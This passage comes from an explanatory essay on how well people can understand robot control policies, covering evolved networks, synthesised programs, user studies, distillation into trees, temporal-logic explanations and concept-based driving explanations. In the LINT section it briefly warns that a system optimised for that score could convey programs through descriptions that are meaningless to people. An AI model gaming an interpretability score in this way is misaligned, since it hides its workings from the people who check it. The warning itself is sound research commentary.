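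He then studied the whole coupled system, which has 16 variables (the 14 neuron states and the object's horizontal and vertical position relative to the agent). Nobody can picture 16 dimensions, so he plotted the two positions against the output of one interneuron. The paths from the 24 starting positions formed two bundles that wound around each other as the agent scanned. When the bundles met on the centre line, the agent caught the object. With wider objects, the bundles unwound, so they met at an earlier crossing or missed each other.

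This explained why the agent often mistakenly caught shapes slightly narrower than a full diamond. It also implied that the agent would wrongly catch diamonds in two other ranges of width. Beer tested wider diamonds and found both ranges, one between about 48 and 54 units and the other starting at about 59.

To find out what shaped the bundles, Beer calculated how fast the agent would eventually move if the object stayed fixed at each point in its field of view. On this map, the agent moves towards the object in some regions, moves away from it in others, and stops in a central region. During a real trial the agent's speed generally lags behind the speed on the map, because the object keeps moving and the neurons take time to respond. This lag carries the agent past the object, which produces the scanning. Circles end up in the central region, but the avoidance regions are larger for diamonds,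 so the agent moves away before they get there. When Beer made the interneurons respond faster, the agent became much worse at telling the shapes apart.

Finally, Beer traced the map and the lag to particular connections. The last scan before a catch ends early because one interneuron suppresses another. He correctly predicted that cutting this connection at that moment would make the agent avoid circles.

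The analysis also explains individual mistakes. The agent misses some circles because it begins its scan late and is still moving too fast when it crosses the central region. Beer found no unit that detected circles or corners, and no combination of interneurons that stood for width. The agent's response also depends on the object's fall. When he held objects still 75 units above the agent, it centred itself under circles and avoided diamonds, but at 50 units it did the reverse. The claim that this network avoids diamonds is therefore true only for objects that fall as they did during its evolution.

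In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, Clark doubts that this kind of explanation, which treats neurons, body and falling object on equal terms, will be enough for more sophisticated agents. A child playing the same game might realise at once that she had moved the wrong way and still be unable to stop. Clark thinks an explanation should separate what she knew from everything else that moved her hand. A similar distinction matters for π0.5. If it produced the right subtask and then dropped the plate, an investigator would want to know that the error was in the movement rather than the choice of task.

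### Is this a small but opaque controller?

Beer's network looks like a counterexample to Søgaard's hypothesis that no model is both small and inference-opaque. It has 70 connections but only 36 independent connection weights, because its left and right sides mirror each other. By comparison, the network that ARC could only partly explain has 432 parameters. Yet Beer needed most of a 35-page paper, many simulations and several kinds of diagram to explain his smaller network.

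In *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, an MIT course paper, Fitzpatrick evolved new agents with the same design, and they also relied on width. He found it "extremely hard" to trace why one interneuron's activation differed slightly between circles and diamonds early in a trial. The activation was correlated with the object's width, but so was every other activation, since every sensor neuron feeds every interneuron and the interneurons all feed one another. He made more progress by disturbing the neurons one at a time, which showed that only two of the five interneurons could reverse the outcome, and only during a limited period.

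Defenders of the size account can reply that the network is transparent and only the coupled system of network, body and surroundings is hard to follow. For an object at a fixed position, Beer could calculate every state the network might settle into and explain those states by its connections. The difficulties start when the agent moves and so changes its own input. Søgaard's definition covers only the model's outputs, not where a body then goes.

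This reply works for the settled states but not so well for the lag. The network has a memory, so its output depends on its history of inputs. Even with no body attached, an engineer who played a recorded history into the network would still have to follow five neurons that continually alter one another. This was part of Fitzpatrick's difficulty.

Beer explained the network well enough to predict mistakes nobody had seen, which counts against calling it opaque. His agent is better evidence that a small controller can take great effort to explain than that experts cannot explain one at all. It is also a single agent, and Beer says that nobody had yet established how far his results extend to others. The agent Fitzpatrick analysed stopped responding to changes of shape after a certain point in the fall, whereas Beer's remained sensitive until very late.

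### What the reader of a program still has to know

The behaviour of a robot running a synthesised program also depends on more than the program's text. Under the rule "brake if d < 0.5 + 0.8v", a robot moving at 5 m/s starts to brake 4.5 metres from an obstacle. If its brakes slow it by 6 m/s every second, it needs 5²/(2 × 6), or about 2.1 metres, and stops before reaching the obstacle. On a wet floor, where the brakes slow it by only 2 m/s every second, it needs 6.25 metres and hits the obstacle at about 2.6 m/s. The rule explains why the robot braked in both cases, but whether it stops in time depends on the floor and the brakes.

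The soccer attacker program synthesised by Holtz and colleagues scored far less often on the real robot than in simulation, although the program was unchanged. Even someone who understood the program perfectly could not have predicted from it alone how much worse the real robot would perform.

Readable programs therefore have a smaller advantage for predicting what a robot will do than for explaining what it just did, but they still have one. An engineer can copy the braking rule straight into the equations of motion, because both use distance and speed, which the engineer can reason about. For π0.5, s(w) is a set of camera images, so a model of the world has to produce realistic images before anyone can calculate the policy's next action. Even then, the calculation predicts a movement without giving a reason for it.

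### Designing the coupling to be simple

Control engineers can reasonably argue that Beer's agent is unrepresentative, because they design many controllers to avoid such entanglement. Beer notes that one can rigorously separate an agent from its environment when the agent's internal state changes much faster than its sensory input. In the lamp example, reducing the lag from 0.5 to 0.02 seconds lowers 4kτ in the nimble body from 4 to 0.16. The robot no longer overshoots, and its motion is very close to dx/dt = −kx, which means that it turns towards the lamp at a speed proportional to the remaining angle. A reader could get that description from the program and one fact about the body.

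Many robots work this way. A robot arm's conventional controller runs fast so that the slower software above it can assume the arm will move where commanded. The controllers in Burke and colleagues' program have the same simple form as the lamp rule, with the remaining distance in place of the angle. For such robots, the objection largely succeeds because, although the coupling is real, engineers have made it predictable enough for the program's text to be a good guide to the robot's behaviour. The objection is less convincing once the robot touches things, since engineers cannot design away effects such as a plate slipping.

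Training and evolution do not inherently favour simple coupling between program, body and surroundings. The algorithm that produced Beer's agent scored only the final distance from the object, and it found a solution that depends on the lag. Learned policies need not exploit the coupling, however, and some VLAs hardly respond to their surroundings, replaying movements to fixed coordinates. Readable code does not guarantee simple coupling either. A synthesiser that scores programs by running them could also find one that works only because of a delay in a particular motor, unless the designer's language rules it out.

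Engineers can test whether a robot's behaviour depends on its body and surroundings as well as its program by changing the controller's speed. If a faster controller only makes the robot respond sooner, the program can be understood more or less on its own. If the robot starts doing something different, as Beer's agent did, the explanation must also include the body and surroundings.

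## Whether people understand synthesised programs

The case for synthesised programs depends on people being able to read them. When Verma and colleagues published the racing program, they assumed it was readable because of how it was built. Other researchers often made the same assumption, printing a program without testing whether readers found it clear. In *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis tested the claim with 93 people, in what they describe as the first systematic evaluation of its kind.

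### Matching programs to videos

Participants were recruited through the mailing lists of two computing science departments in different countries. One group of 33 judged synthesised programs for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. Karel was designed for teaching programming, so its language is meant to be easy. The other group of 60 judged synthesised programs for MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which units gather resources, construct buildings and fight.

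Participants first read a tutorial on the task and the language and answered review questions. For each program, they then rated from 1 to 5 how interpretable it was, and chose the video that best matched its behaviour. These are the results for Karel:

| Program | Task | Lines | Average rating | Correct video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | reach a marker on a staircase | 5 | 4.25 | 75% |
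| Maze | reach a marker in a maze | 7 | 4.03 | 69% |
| Seeder | put a marker in every cell | 12 | 2.53 | 66% |
| FourCorners | put a marker in each corner | 12 | 2.94 | 56% |
| TopOff | add a marker to every marker in the bottom row | 14 | 3.09 | 31% |

The StairClimber program repeats four commands until Karel reaches a marker: turn left, move, turn right, move. Each repetition takes Karel up one step, which is easy to picture. This is the TopOff program, in simplified notation:

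```
move
repeat 10 times:
    if there is a marker here:
        while the right is clear:
            move, move
        put down a marker
        while the left is not clear:
            turn left, move, turn left, move, turn right
    move
```

Karel starts in the bottom-left corner. If it faces along the bottom row, it has a wall on its right and open grid on its left, so neither inner loop runs. At each cell, Karel just adds a marker if there is one already, then moves on. But nobody can work this out from the program alone, because it doesn't specify which way Karel is facing. The two unused loops may be part of the reason so few people chose the right video.

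Bashir and colleagues do not report how many videos each question offered, so the chance level is unknown. Guessing would be right 33% of the time with three videos and 25% with four. The 95% confidence interval for TopOff runs from about 18% to 45%, so the participants may have done no better than guessing on that program.

High scores are also hard to interpret. Seeder got the lowest rating, yet about two-thirds of participants chose the right video. Some said afterwards that they could easily rule out certain options, so participants may have recognised the correct behaviour without being able to follow the program.

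### Adding code that does nothing

Bashir and colleagues took two synthesised programs for MicroRTS, each 11 lines long, and made a 23-line version of each by adding code that did not affect how the units behaved. One added line, for example, orders fighting units to harvest resources, which only workers can do. A reader has to know this rule to see that the line has no effect.

| Program | Rating, original | Rating, with useless code | Correct video, original | Correct video, with useless code |
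|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.90 | 3.40 | 56% | 49% |
| Second | 3.90 | 3.19 | 59% | 40% |

The fall in ratings was statistically significant for both programs. The fall in correct answers was large for the second program but not significant for either. Each pair of programs used the same language and produced the same behaviour, so the lower ratings must come from how the programs were written. A language with well-defined terms evidently does not make every program written in it equally clear.

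A synthesis search that scores programs only by their reward does not penalise lines that never run, so these lines can remain in the final program. A human programmer would normally delete them, or at least add a comment. Verma and colleagues preferred programs with fewer "if" statements, which was a partial safeguard.

### Language models as substitute readers

User studies are slow and expensive. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) proposed LINT (short for "LLM-based interpretability"), a score that needs no participants, though they still regarded user studies as the gold standard.

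A language model first reads the program and describes its behaviour in ordinary English. It must not use programming jargon or give line-by-line instructions, and a second copy of the model checks that it has obeyed. A third copy sees only the description and the rules of the programming language, and tries to write the program again. Software then compares the original program π with the rebuilt program π′. One version of the score is the share of situations in which they choose the same action,

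(1/|S|) Σ 1[π(s) = π′(s)],

where S is a set of situations that the original program encountered, |S| is their number, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they do not. The researchers average the result over several attempts.

The ban on jargon is essential because, without it, the first copy could describe a neural network by listing its weights, and the third could rebuild the network perfectly even though nobody had understood it.

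For the Maze program, the model wrote that Karel prefers to turn right, otherwise turns left until the way ahead is clear, and stops at a marker. From this description, another copy of the model produced a program with a different structure but identical behaviour. Other attempts were less successful, and the average score for Maze was 0.63. StairClimber scored 0.93, and the other three Karel programs each scored below 0.05.

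Bashir and colleagues then compared the scores with their participants' answers. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean none.

| Correlation of LINT with | Karel | MicroRTS |
|---|---|---|
| people's ratings | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| correct choice of video | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The correlations are statistically significant but weak, especially with the video question, which is the better test of understanding. LINT separates very clear programs from very unclear ones, and its scores fell when the researchers added useless code. However, it gave Seeder a very low score, even though people recognised Seeder's behaviour nearly as often as Maze's. Asking the language model to rate the programs directly worked even worse. Its ratings had a correlation of only 0.02 with people's ratings for Karel, and it rated TopOff as more interpretable than Maze.

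LINT scores also depend on the language model used. Bashir and colleagues used GPT-4, and a stronger model might rebuild programs that GPT-4 could not, even if those programs were no clearer to people. The researchers warn against optimising program synthesis for the score, because the system could learn to convey the program through descriptions that make no sense to a person.

The user studies did not include a neural network. Bashir and colleagues expect networks to get low LINT scores, since nobody is likely to describe an agent's behaviour by inspecting its weights, but they did not check this. Their results are good evidence that some synthesised programs are much easier to understand than others, but they do not show how much easier any of them is to understand than a network that does the same job.

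### Easy arithmetic without an explanation

Researchers also use running time and size as stand-ins for simulatability, since a policy that takes a computer few operations should take a person few steps. A 2025 comparison of about 40,000 policies used both measures and found that no class of policy was best across tasks.

Running time and program size are both unreliable measures of how easy a policy is to read. Running times are comparable only if all the policies run as the same kind of code. A network that uses fast array operations may finish sooner than a short program that runs line by line, but that doesn't make the network easier to read. Longer programs tended to get lower ratings in the user studies, but among the C programs that Bashir and colleagues examined, a deliberately obscure one for calculating π has 6 lines, while a clear version has 11.

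The mountain-car task, a standard test problem, illustrates a deeper problem. A car sits in a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on the right, but its engine is too weak to drive it straight up. The policy receives the car's position x, which is about −0.5 at the bottom of the valley, and its velocity v, which is positive when the car moves right. Suppose the program pushes right if 0.1x + 10v + 0.05 is above zero and otherwise pushes left.

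| Position x | Velocity v | 0.1x | 10v | Sum with 0.05 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.20 | −0.20 | push left |
| −0.5 | +0.02 | −0.05 | +0.20 | +0.20 | push right |

Anyone can do these sums, so the program easily passes Lipton's test of simulatability. But someone who has done them may still not know why the program ever pushes the car left, away from the goal. The explanation is that it pushes the car in the direction the car is already moving. Each push adds energy, as on a playground swing, so the car climbs a little higher each time until it gets over the hill.

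The program has no term for energy or swinging, so readers have to work out an explanation in those terms themselves. They might notice that the velocity term usually decides the outcome. Between positions −1.2 and 0.6, the rest of the sum only varies from −0.07 to 0.11, while 10v is 0.2 at a velocity of just 0.02. Readers also need to know that the car is in a valley, which is information the program does not contain.

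Even then, the explanation is not completely faithful. At position 0.3 with a velocity of −0.004, the sum is 0.03 − 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.04, so the car pushes right while it is rolling left. The explanation helps readers understand the strategy but leads them to the wrong answer here. They can get the right answer by doing the arithmetic, but may never understand the strategy that way. Running time and size reflect only the effort of doing the arithmetic.

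### Writing a network as a program

The mountain-car program makes its decision with a weighted sum, as the units of a neural network do. Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, show how similar programs and neural networks can be. Their networks use the same kind of unit as the two-unit braking network. These units are piecewise linear, meaning that each follows a straight-line formula when it is active and outputs zero when it is not.

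Once we know which units are active, the rest of the network reduces to a single weighted sum of the inputs. A program can therefore check the units one at a time to see which are active, then apply the right sum. The result is an oblique decision tree, which branches on weighted sums instead of single quantities.

For the braking network, the units were h1 = max(0, 0.3v − d + 5) and h2 = max(0, 0.5v + 1), and the robot braked when they added up to more than 5.5. If the robot is moving forward, h2 is always active, so only h1 needs a question:

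```
if 0.3v - d + 5 > 0
then brake if 0.8v - d + 6 > 5.5
else brake if 0.5v + 1 > 5.5
```

The second line adds the formulas for h1 and h2. The third uses h2 alone and causes the needless braking above 9 m/s.

Orfanos and Lelis prove that this works for any fully connected network of such units with a single linear or logistic output. The tree gives the same output as the network for every input. It is also a program, written in a language of "if", "then", "else" and weighted sums that other researchers had already used for programmatic policies. If every program in that language were readable, every one of these networks would be readable once translated.

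The problem is the size of the translated tree. Each path through it has one test for each unit in the network. Lee and Jaakkola (2019) write in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* that M units are enough to represent a tree with 2^M end points, which is 65,536 for 16 units. Verma and colleagues' racing program imitated a network with three layers of 600 units. A network of this size made of such units would need 1,800 tests for a single decision, each on a weighted sum of up to 29 sensor readings.

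A policy is not readable just because it is a program. Bashir and colleagues accept this and expect that people with general programming experience would find oblique trees uninterpretable, though experts might understand small ones with few terms in each sum.

Advocates of synthesis can reply that they never meant to defend every program. The conditions in the soccer program of Holtz and colleagues, for instance, compare physically meaningful features with thresholds, and its language rules out sums such as 0.3v − d + 5, which combine a speed with a distance. This defence is reasonable, but it implies that such programs are readable because their terms are carefully chosen and their length is limited, rather than simply because they are programs. Both the representation account and the size account predict that they are easier to read than a large oblique tree. The proof doesn't extend to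 π0.5 either, because transformers also multiply input-dependent quantities by one another, and piecewise-linear units do not.

### Comparing readable policies with networks

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) asked 15 people to work out what policies for balancing a pole on a moving cart would do in five situations, using a decision tree, a list of rules and a network. Participants finished faster with the tree and the list and rated them as easier to interpret and use, but the paper did not report how many answers were correct. The researchers had simplified the network's weights to make the calculations less frustrating. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up.

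*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) describes a closer comparison, which also measured accuracy. Its readable policies are decision trees with short weighted sums at their leaves. The researchers trained these trees by reinforcement learning rather than searching for them, but such a tree can be written directly as an if-else program. In an online survey, 34 people received a tree, a paragraph stating the same rules, and a network. For each policy, they calculated the acceleration and lane-change outputs of a simulated car for three different inputs, giving six answers.

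Participants were more accurate with the tree than with the network, and they were faster with either the tree or the paragraph than with the network. Results for the tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly. Neither practice nor a picture of the traffic improved the results.

The trees also drove about as well as the networks. On a simulated stretch of the I-94 highway in Michigan, a tree with 49 parameters earned an average reward of 911, while networks with 46, 862 and 71,426 parameters earned 907, 901 and 897. Size might explain why participants found the network harder, but only if they saw one of the two larger ones, since the smallest had fewer parameters than the tree. Whichever network they saw, the task was to calculate individual outputs, and the mountain-car program shows that people can do this without understanding what a policy is meant to achieve.

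In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) instead asked people to predict behaviour. The 231 participants watched short videos of a simulated car on a three-lane highway and chose its next series of actions from five options. They then received the car's policy and predicted again. The policy was small, with at most three yes-or-no questions before each action. Each person saw it as either a tree, a text, a simplified text or an if-else program.

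People given the tree made more correct predictions than those given either text. On a measure of improvement that accounted for confidence, both the tree and the program did better than the simplified text. But participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program, and they found the program hardest to use. One person with little programming experience called it "functionally useless". Participants with less computer science experience also benefited relatively more from the simplified text when making predictions.

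All four forms contained the same rules, so the differences came from the presentation and the readers. The form people liked best was not the one that helped them most, which is a reason to distrust ratings. The study used a simulated car and did not include a network.

More recent studies also ask people to predict what an agent will do, but they test other kinds of help. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), participants learned the policies of simulated robots from examples, then predicted their actions in new grid worlds. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants read plain-language explanations and predicted the next moves of simulated rescue agents. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), which is about software that represents other agents' behaviour as code, had people predict the actions of agents that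 followed hand-written programs. None of these experiments measured how much reading code helps people predict a physical robot's actions.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would measure how accurately people predict a robot's actions from a program and from a network that perform the same task equally well. Ideally, the two policies would behave identically, so that neither was easier to predict for reasons unrelated to its form. The braking robot's two-unit network and its symbolic equivalent, "brake if d < 0.5 + 0.8v or v > 9", are such a pair.

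Researchers could randomly assign people to see the rule, the network or only videos of the robot. The video group would show how well people can predict the robot from common sense, which is often enough if the robot behaves sensibly. All three groups would predict what the robot does over the next few seconds in situations they had not seen, without running the policy on a computer. Some situations should be ones where common sense fails, such as driving at 10 m/s on a clear road. The researchers could also ask what would change if the robot were slower or the obstacle further away, to check whether people understood the reason for the action.

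Adding larger policies would help to show whether policies are hard to understand because of their size or because of how they are represented. If size is the cause, people should do about equally well with a program and a network of the same size, whereas if representation is the cause, they should do better with the program at every size. The researchers could then repeat the test on a physical robot with a wet floor or worn brakes, to find out how much of any advantage remains when the outcome also depends on the robot's body and surroundings.

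## Whether a trained controller can be restated in readable terms

The translation by Orfanos and Lelis turns certain networks into programs that give the same outputs, but the program for a large network is far too long to read. A readable restatement of a large policy therefore has to leave something out. Researchers have tried imitating the network with a small program, describing its behaviour in logic, making it decide using named concepts, and supplying it with reasons in words. People may find such a restatement easy to follow even when it misdescribes the policy.

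### Brevity against faithfulness

One can write the choice of a restatement g as a minimisation,

minimise E(g) + λ S(g),

where E(g) is the share of situations in which g gives a different action from the network, S(g) is the size of g, and λ sets how much error is acceptable for the sake of a shorter text.

Take the two-unit braking network, which stops the robot if d < 0.5 + 0.8v or v > 9. Suppose the robot brakes at 10% of the moments in a set of recordings, and at 1% of all moments it brakes only because v is above 9. If each condition counts as one unit of size, the costs are:

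| Restatement | Error E | Size S | Cost, λ = 0.005 | Cost, λ = 0.02 | Cost, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never brakes | 0.10 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| brakes if d < 0.5 + 0.8v | 0.01 | 1 | 0.015 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| brakes if d < 0.5 + 0.8v or v > 9 | 0 | 2 | 0.010 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

The smallest λ selects the exact rule, and the middle one selects the short rule. The largest selects "never brakes", which is useless even though it is right 90% of the time.

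The choice of rule depends on the recordings as well as on λ. If the robot never goes faster than 9 m/s in them, the short rule has no errors, and the minimisation will never select the exact rule, however small λ is. The choice also depends on how errors are weighted. Here every wrong prediction counts equally, although failing to predict a sudden stop on a clear road could be much more serious than being slightly wrong about when the robot starts to brake.

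### Imitation by a decision tree

Distillation means fitting a smaller or more readable model, the student, to imitate a trained network, the teacher. The best-known method for policies is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. Its student is a decision tree, and it works in rounds:

1. The teacher controls the robot in the first round. In later rounds, the latest student does.
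2. For every state the robot visits, the algorithm records the action the teacher would choose there.
3. It adds these cases to those from earlier rounds and draws a training set from the whole collection, picking cases more often if a mistake in them would be costly.
4. It fits a new tree to the training set and returns to step 1. After the last round, it keeps the tree that performed best.

Letting the student act exposes it to the situations its own mistakes lead to, as in Verma and colleagues' search for a racing program. The weighting in step 3 is new. For a state s, the weight is

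V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the total future reward if the robot takes action a now and then follows the teacher, V(s) is the total if it follows the teacher from the start, and the minimum is over all actions.

Suppose the braking robot can still earn 100 points. Braking needlessly for an obstacle 40 metres ahead would reduce this to 98, so the weight is 2. Driving on with an obstacle 4 metres ahead would end the run and reduce it to 0, so the weight is 100. The second case is 50 times as likely to enter the training set.

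Bastani and colleagues prove that the reward a student loses over a run is, on average, the sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over the states it visits, where a is the student's action. For example, ten needless stops that lose 2 points each lose less in total than a single failure to brake that loses 100. They also construct a task in which a student that disagrees with the teacher at a tiny share of steps earns nothing, while another that disagrees far more often earns almost the full reward.

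The weighting favours students of the second kind, which is sensible for someone who wants a good policy but can mislead someone who wants an explanation. If a robot can pass a post equally well on either side, the teacher might always go left while the student goes right. The student loses no reward, but anyone who uses the tree to explain the teacher will get the direction wrong. *MoËT* (2019), which distils policies into mixtures of trees, therefore measures a student's reward separately from its fidelity, or how closely it matches the teacher.

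Engineers can avoid the problem by discarding the teacher and running the tree. Bastani and colleagues planned to do this because they wanted policies that software could verify. Their trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and earned perfect scores on the video game Pong, a simpler version of it, and the task of balancing a pole on a cart. For the simpler Pong, a solver found a starting position from which the tree would lose. After the researchers lengthened the paddle slightly, the solver proved that the tree never loses.

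All the inputs were named quantities, such as the ball's position, rather than images. The trees were about ten times smaller than those from an earlier method without the weighting, but *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees still don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

### Programs from recorded behaviour

Sometimes researchers can't query the teacher because they have only a trace, a record of what the agent did. Program induction looks for a short program that reproduces the trace. For example, Burke and colleagues' method turns one recording of a robot arm into a loop. Other researchers have extracted finite-state machines from neural policies. The states might be "searching" and "carrying".

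Suppose a cleaning robot starts in the corner of a small square room, and its trace reads "forward, forward, turn left" four times over. Two short programs reproduce it:

```
A: repeat 4 times: forward, forward, turn left
B: repeat 4 times: forward until blocked, turn left
```

Program A describes a fixed routine, while program B describes a robot that responds to walls. Both match the trace perfectly and are about equally short, so the minimisation does not favour either. In a room twice as wide, A would turn in the middle of the floor and B at the wall. This test requires a working robot, so an investigator who has only the trace from a wrecked one cannot use it to decide between the programs.

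If the programming language had no term for "blocked", the search would have to return A, even if the network responds to walls.

### A formula for the whole run

A restatement can describe what a policy achieves over a whole run rather than its individual actions. Temporal logic suits this because it has operators for time, including F ("at some point") and G ("at every moment"). *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran, 2026) presents TLNet, which generates temporal logic formulas for a trained policy.

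Engineers first supply the terms, most of which state that two objects are close together. The researchers then record 500 runs of the trained policy and 500 runs in which the robot moves at random. TLNet searches for a formula that is true of the first set and false of the second. The formula always combines a condition the policy achieves at some point with one it maintains throughout the run. Each term has a weight for its importance, and software adjusts these weights as it would those of a neural network.

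To keep the formula short, TLNet discards terms that behave similarly in both sets of runs. During training, it adds a penalty for repeated terms to the classification error, much like λS(g) above. It then removes the smallest remaining weight, retrains, and repeats.

In one simulated task, a robot has to reach a goal while a chaser pursues it. TLNet's most frequent formula was, in simplified notation,

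0.5 F[1.0 robot at goal] ∧ 0.5 G[1.0 not (chaser at robot)].

Read aloud, this is "at some point the robot reaches the goal, and at every moment it stays clear of the chaser, and the two count equally". Yuasa and colleagues ran TLNet ten times on each policy, with these results for three of the seven:

| Task | Most frequent formula, in words | Share of TLNet runs that gave it | Average accuracy |
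|---|---|---|---|
| Escaping a chaser | reaches the goal; always stays clear of the chaser | 70% | 97% |
| Pushing a block | the block reaches the target; the gripper is always at the block or the block at the target | 100% | 99% |
| Capture the flag, against an opponent with mixed tactics | reaches the opponent's flag; always either is there or keeps the opponent off its own flag | 60% | 87% |

Accuracy is the share of unseen runs that the formula assigns to the right set. The older methods in the comparison had similar accuracy, but their formulas were mostly longer or lacked one of the two parts.

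The block-pushing formula has the best figures in the table, but it does not mention the obstacle that the robot was supposed to avoid disturbing. Yuasa and colleagues think this is probably because the gripper touched the obstacle too rarely in the recordings. If a randomly moving arm also seldom touches it, a rule about avoiding the obstacle would not help TLNet distinguish the trained policy from random movement. An engineer who relied on the formula could conclude that the policy ignores obstacles.

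The explanation thus depends on what the policy is compared with. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses this by searching for formulas that separate desirable strategies from undesirable ones. Such formulas are more informative than a comparison with random movement for an engineer choosing between two competent policies.

An operator can learn from such a formula what the robot is likely to achieve, but not why it has just swerved left, since many different routes satisfy "reaches the goal and stays clear of the chaser". Yuasa and colleagues leave user studies to future work, so it is also unknown whether people find the formulas helpful.

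### Concepts in the decision path

Trees, induced programs and formulas all describe a network from outside. Researchers can instead alter the network so that every decision must pass through named quantities. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues did this for a self-driving car from the company Motional, with a system called CW-Net, short for concept-wrapper network. *Nature* published the work in September 2026, but the details below come from the 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*.

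The car's original planner is a network trained on 80 hours of human driving. Separate perception software gives it a description of the road, the route and nearby road users. The network generates several candidate paths and encodes each path and the scene together as a list of numbers. Its final layer then scores how closely each path resembles human driving, and the car follows the highest-scoring path.

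Kenny and colleagues replaced the final layer with two new ones, so that

score of path τ = R′(C(E(h, τ))),

where h is the encoded scene and E is the existing encoder. C is a classifier that turns the encoder's numbers into probabilities for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". R′ scores the path using only those probabilities. The researchers trained C on labelled scenes and trained R′ to prefer the same paths as the original planner, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. In simulation, CW-Net's driving scores differed from the original planner's by less than 1%.

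#### The traffic cone and the cyclist

On a closed course, the car kept stopping next to a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed that the cone was the cause. But the dashboard, which displayed the concept probabilities, showed that the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped, although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped at the same place with a similar pattern of speed and probability, which ruled out the driver's explanation. According to Kenny and colleagues, the planner was treating the scene like training scenes that contained a stopped vehicle. They acknowledge that CW-Net cannot explain why the network classified the scene that way.

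In another test, the car stopped safely every time it approached a cyclist, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed and began to engage the self-driving mode at lower speeds. A later analysis found that the perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. A separate rule-based safety system had stopped the car. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes this system as an emergency braking procedure that took over when the car got too close.

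The low reading correctly suggested that something was wrong, but it did not explain the stop, which software outside CW-Net had caused. An explanation can be faithful to one part of a robot's software but incomplete for the whole robot.

#### How far the labels can be trusted

R′ receives only the concept probabilities, so they determine which path the planner chooses. However, a concept's name often doesn't fit the scene in which C detects it. On scenes kept out of training, C detected 77% of the cases in which a concept applied, but on average only 23% of its detections were correct. "Approaching stopped vehicle" is therefore best read as "the network is responding as it does to scenes with that label".

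The dashboard also displays only the chosen path's probabilities, although the planner computes a separate set for every candidate path. Suppose that stopping and driving on both have a 70% probability for "approaching stopped vehicle" but differ in their probabilities for "close to another vehicle". Only the second concept can explain the choice, but a driver would probably notice the 70% and wrongly attribute the choice to the first. A fuller explanation would compare the chosen path with the alternatives.

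#### The user studies

Kenny and colleagues tested the explanations online with 120 people, who followed the events of the road tests. In another of those tests, which used a variant of the architecture, the car stopped because of parked vehicles, but the driver thought it was stopping for a drop-off zone. One group received CW-Net's explanations and the other received generic ones. Participants then rated their agreement with the driver's mistaken first impression on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 with generic ones.

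Giving up a wrong belief is easier than predicting what the car will do next. The version in *Nature* comes closer to testing prediction. According to The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, one of its studies involved 9 experts from Motional and 30 other people. Another analysed 99 participants, comparing concept explanations with information about speed and steering. The concept explanations improved predictions, including those of surprising events. Whether they reduce crashes is unknown.

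### Reasons in words

In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026), who helped develop CW-Net, contrasts it with explanations in ordinary language, which people can understand but may be inaccurate. A language model can give a convincing reason for almost any movement, whether or not that reason affected the movement.

*ARC*, a 2026 method for training robot models, tries to make a model's words influence the robot's actions. It starts with about 75,000 existing recordings of robot arms and uses software to add explanations, called traces, at 1.2 million moments. Each trace covers the present state, a cause, a possible consequence, an intended effect, the next action, something to avoid, and whether the task is complete. For a robot holding a mug, a trace might record that a bowl is blocking the shelf, that letting go now would knock the bowl over, and that the arm should therefore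 move left.

The developers then trained existing policies, including π0.5, to predict the recorded movement from the images, the instruction and the trace. A policy could learn to ignore the trace, because the images and instruction are often enough to predict the movement. For π0.5, the developers therefore included traces that contradict the recorded movement and added a penalty designed to make the policy respond differently to true and contradictory traces.

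These are the success rates:

| Policy | Test | Before | With ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | RoboLab-120, simulated | 28.0% | 45.3% |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | RoboLab-120, simulated | 36.8% | 48.8% |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | RoboLab-Reasoning-50, simulated | 11.0% | 61.0% |
| π0.5 | real robots | 9.5% | 91.7% |

Extra training alone does not seem to explain the gains. A version of Cosmos3-Nano-Policy trained with instructions but no traces needed about 4.3 times as many updates as the ARC version to reach the same level, which the ARC version then exceeded. Policies also did better with complete traces than with partial ones, which suggests that they use more of the trace than the line that names the next action.

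While the robot is working, a separate vision-language model generates the traces, about once a second in the developers' example. The policy takes the latest trace as input, much like an instruction from a person, and carries out actions in one-second chunks. The traces therefore don't describe the policy's own calculations, and they may be out of date by the time the arm moves.

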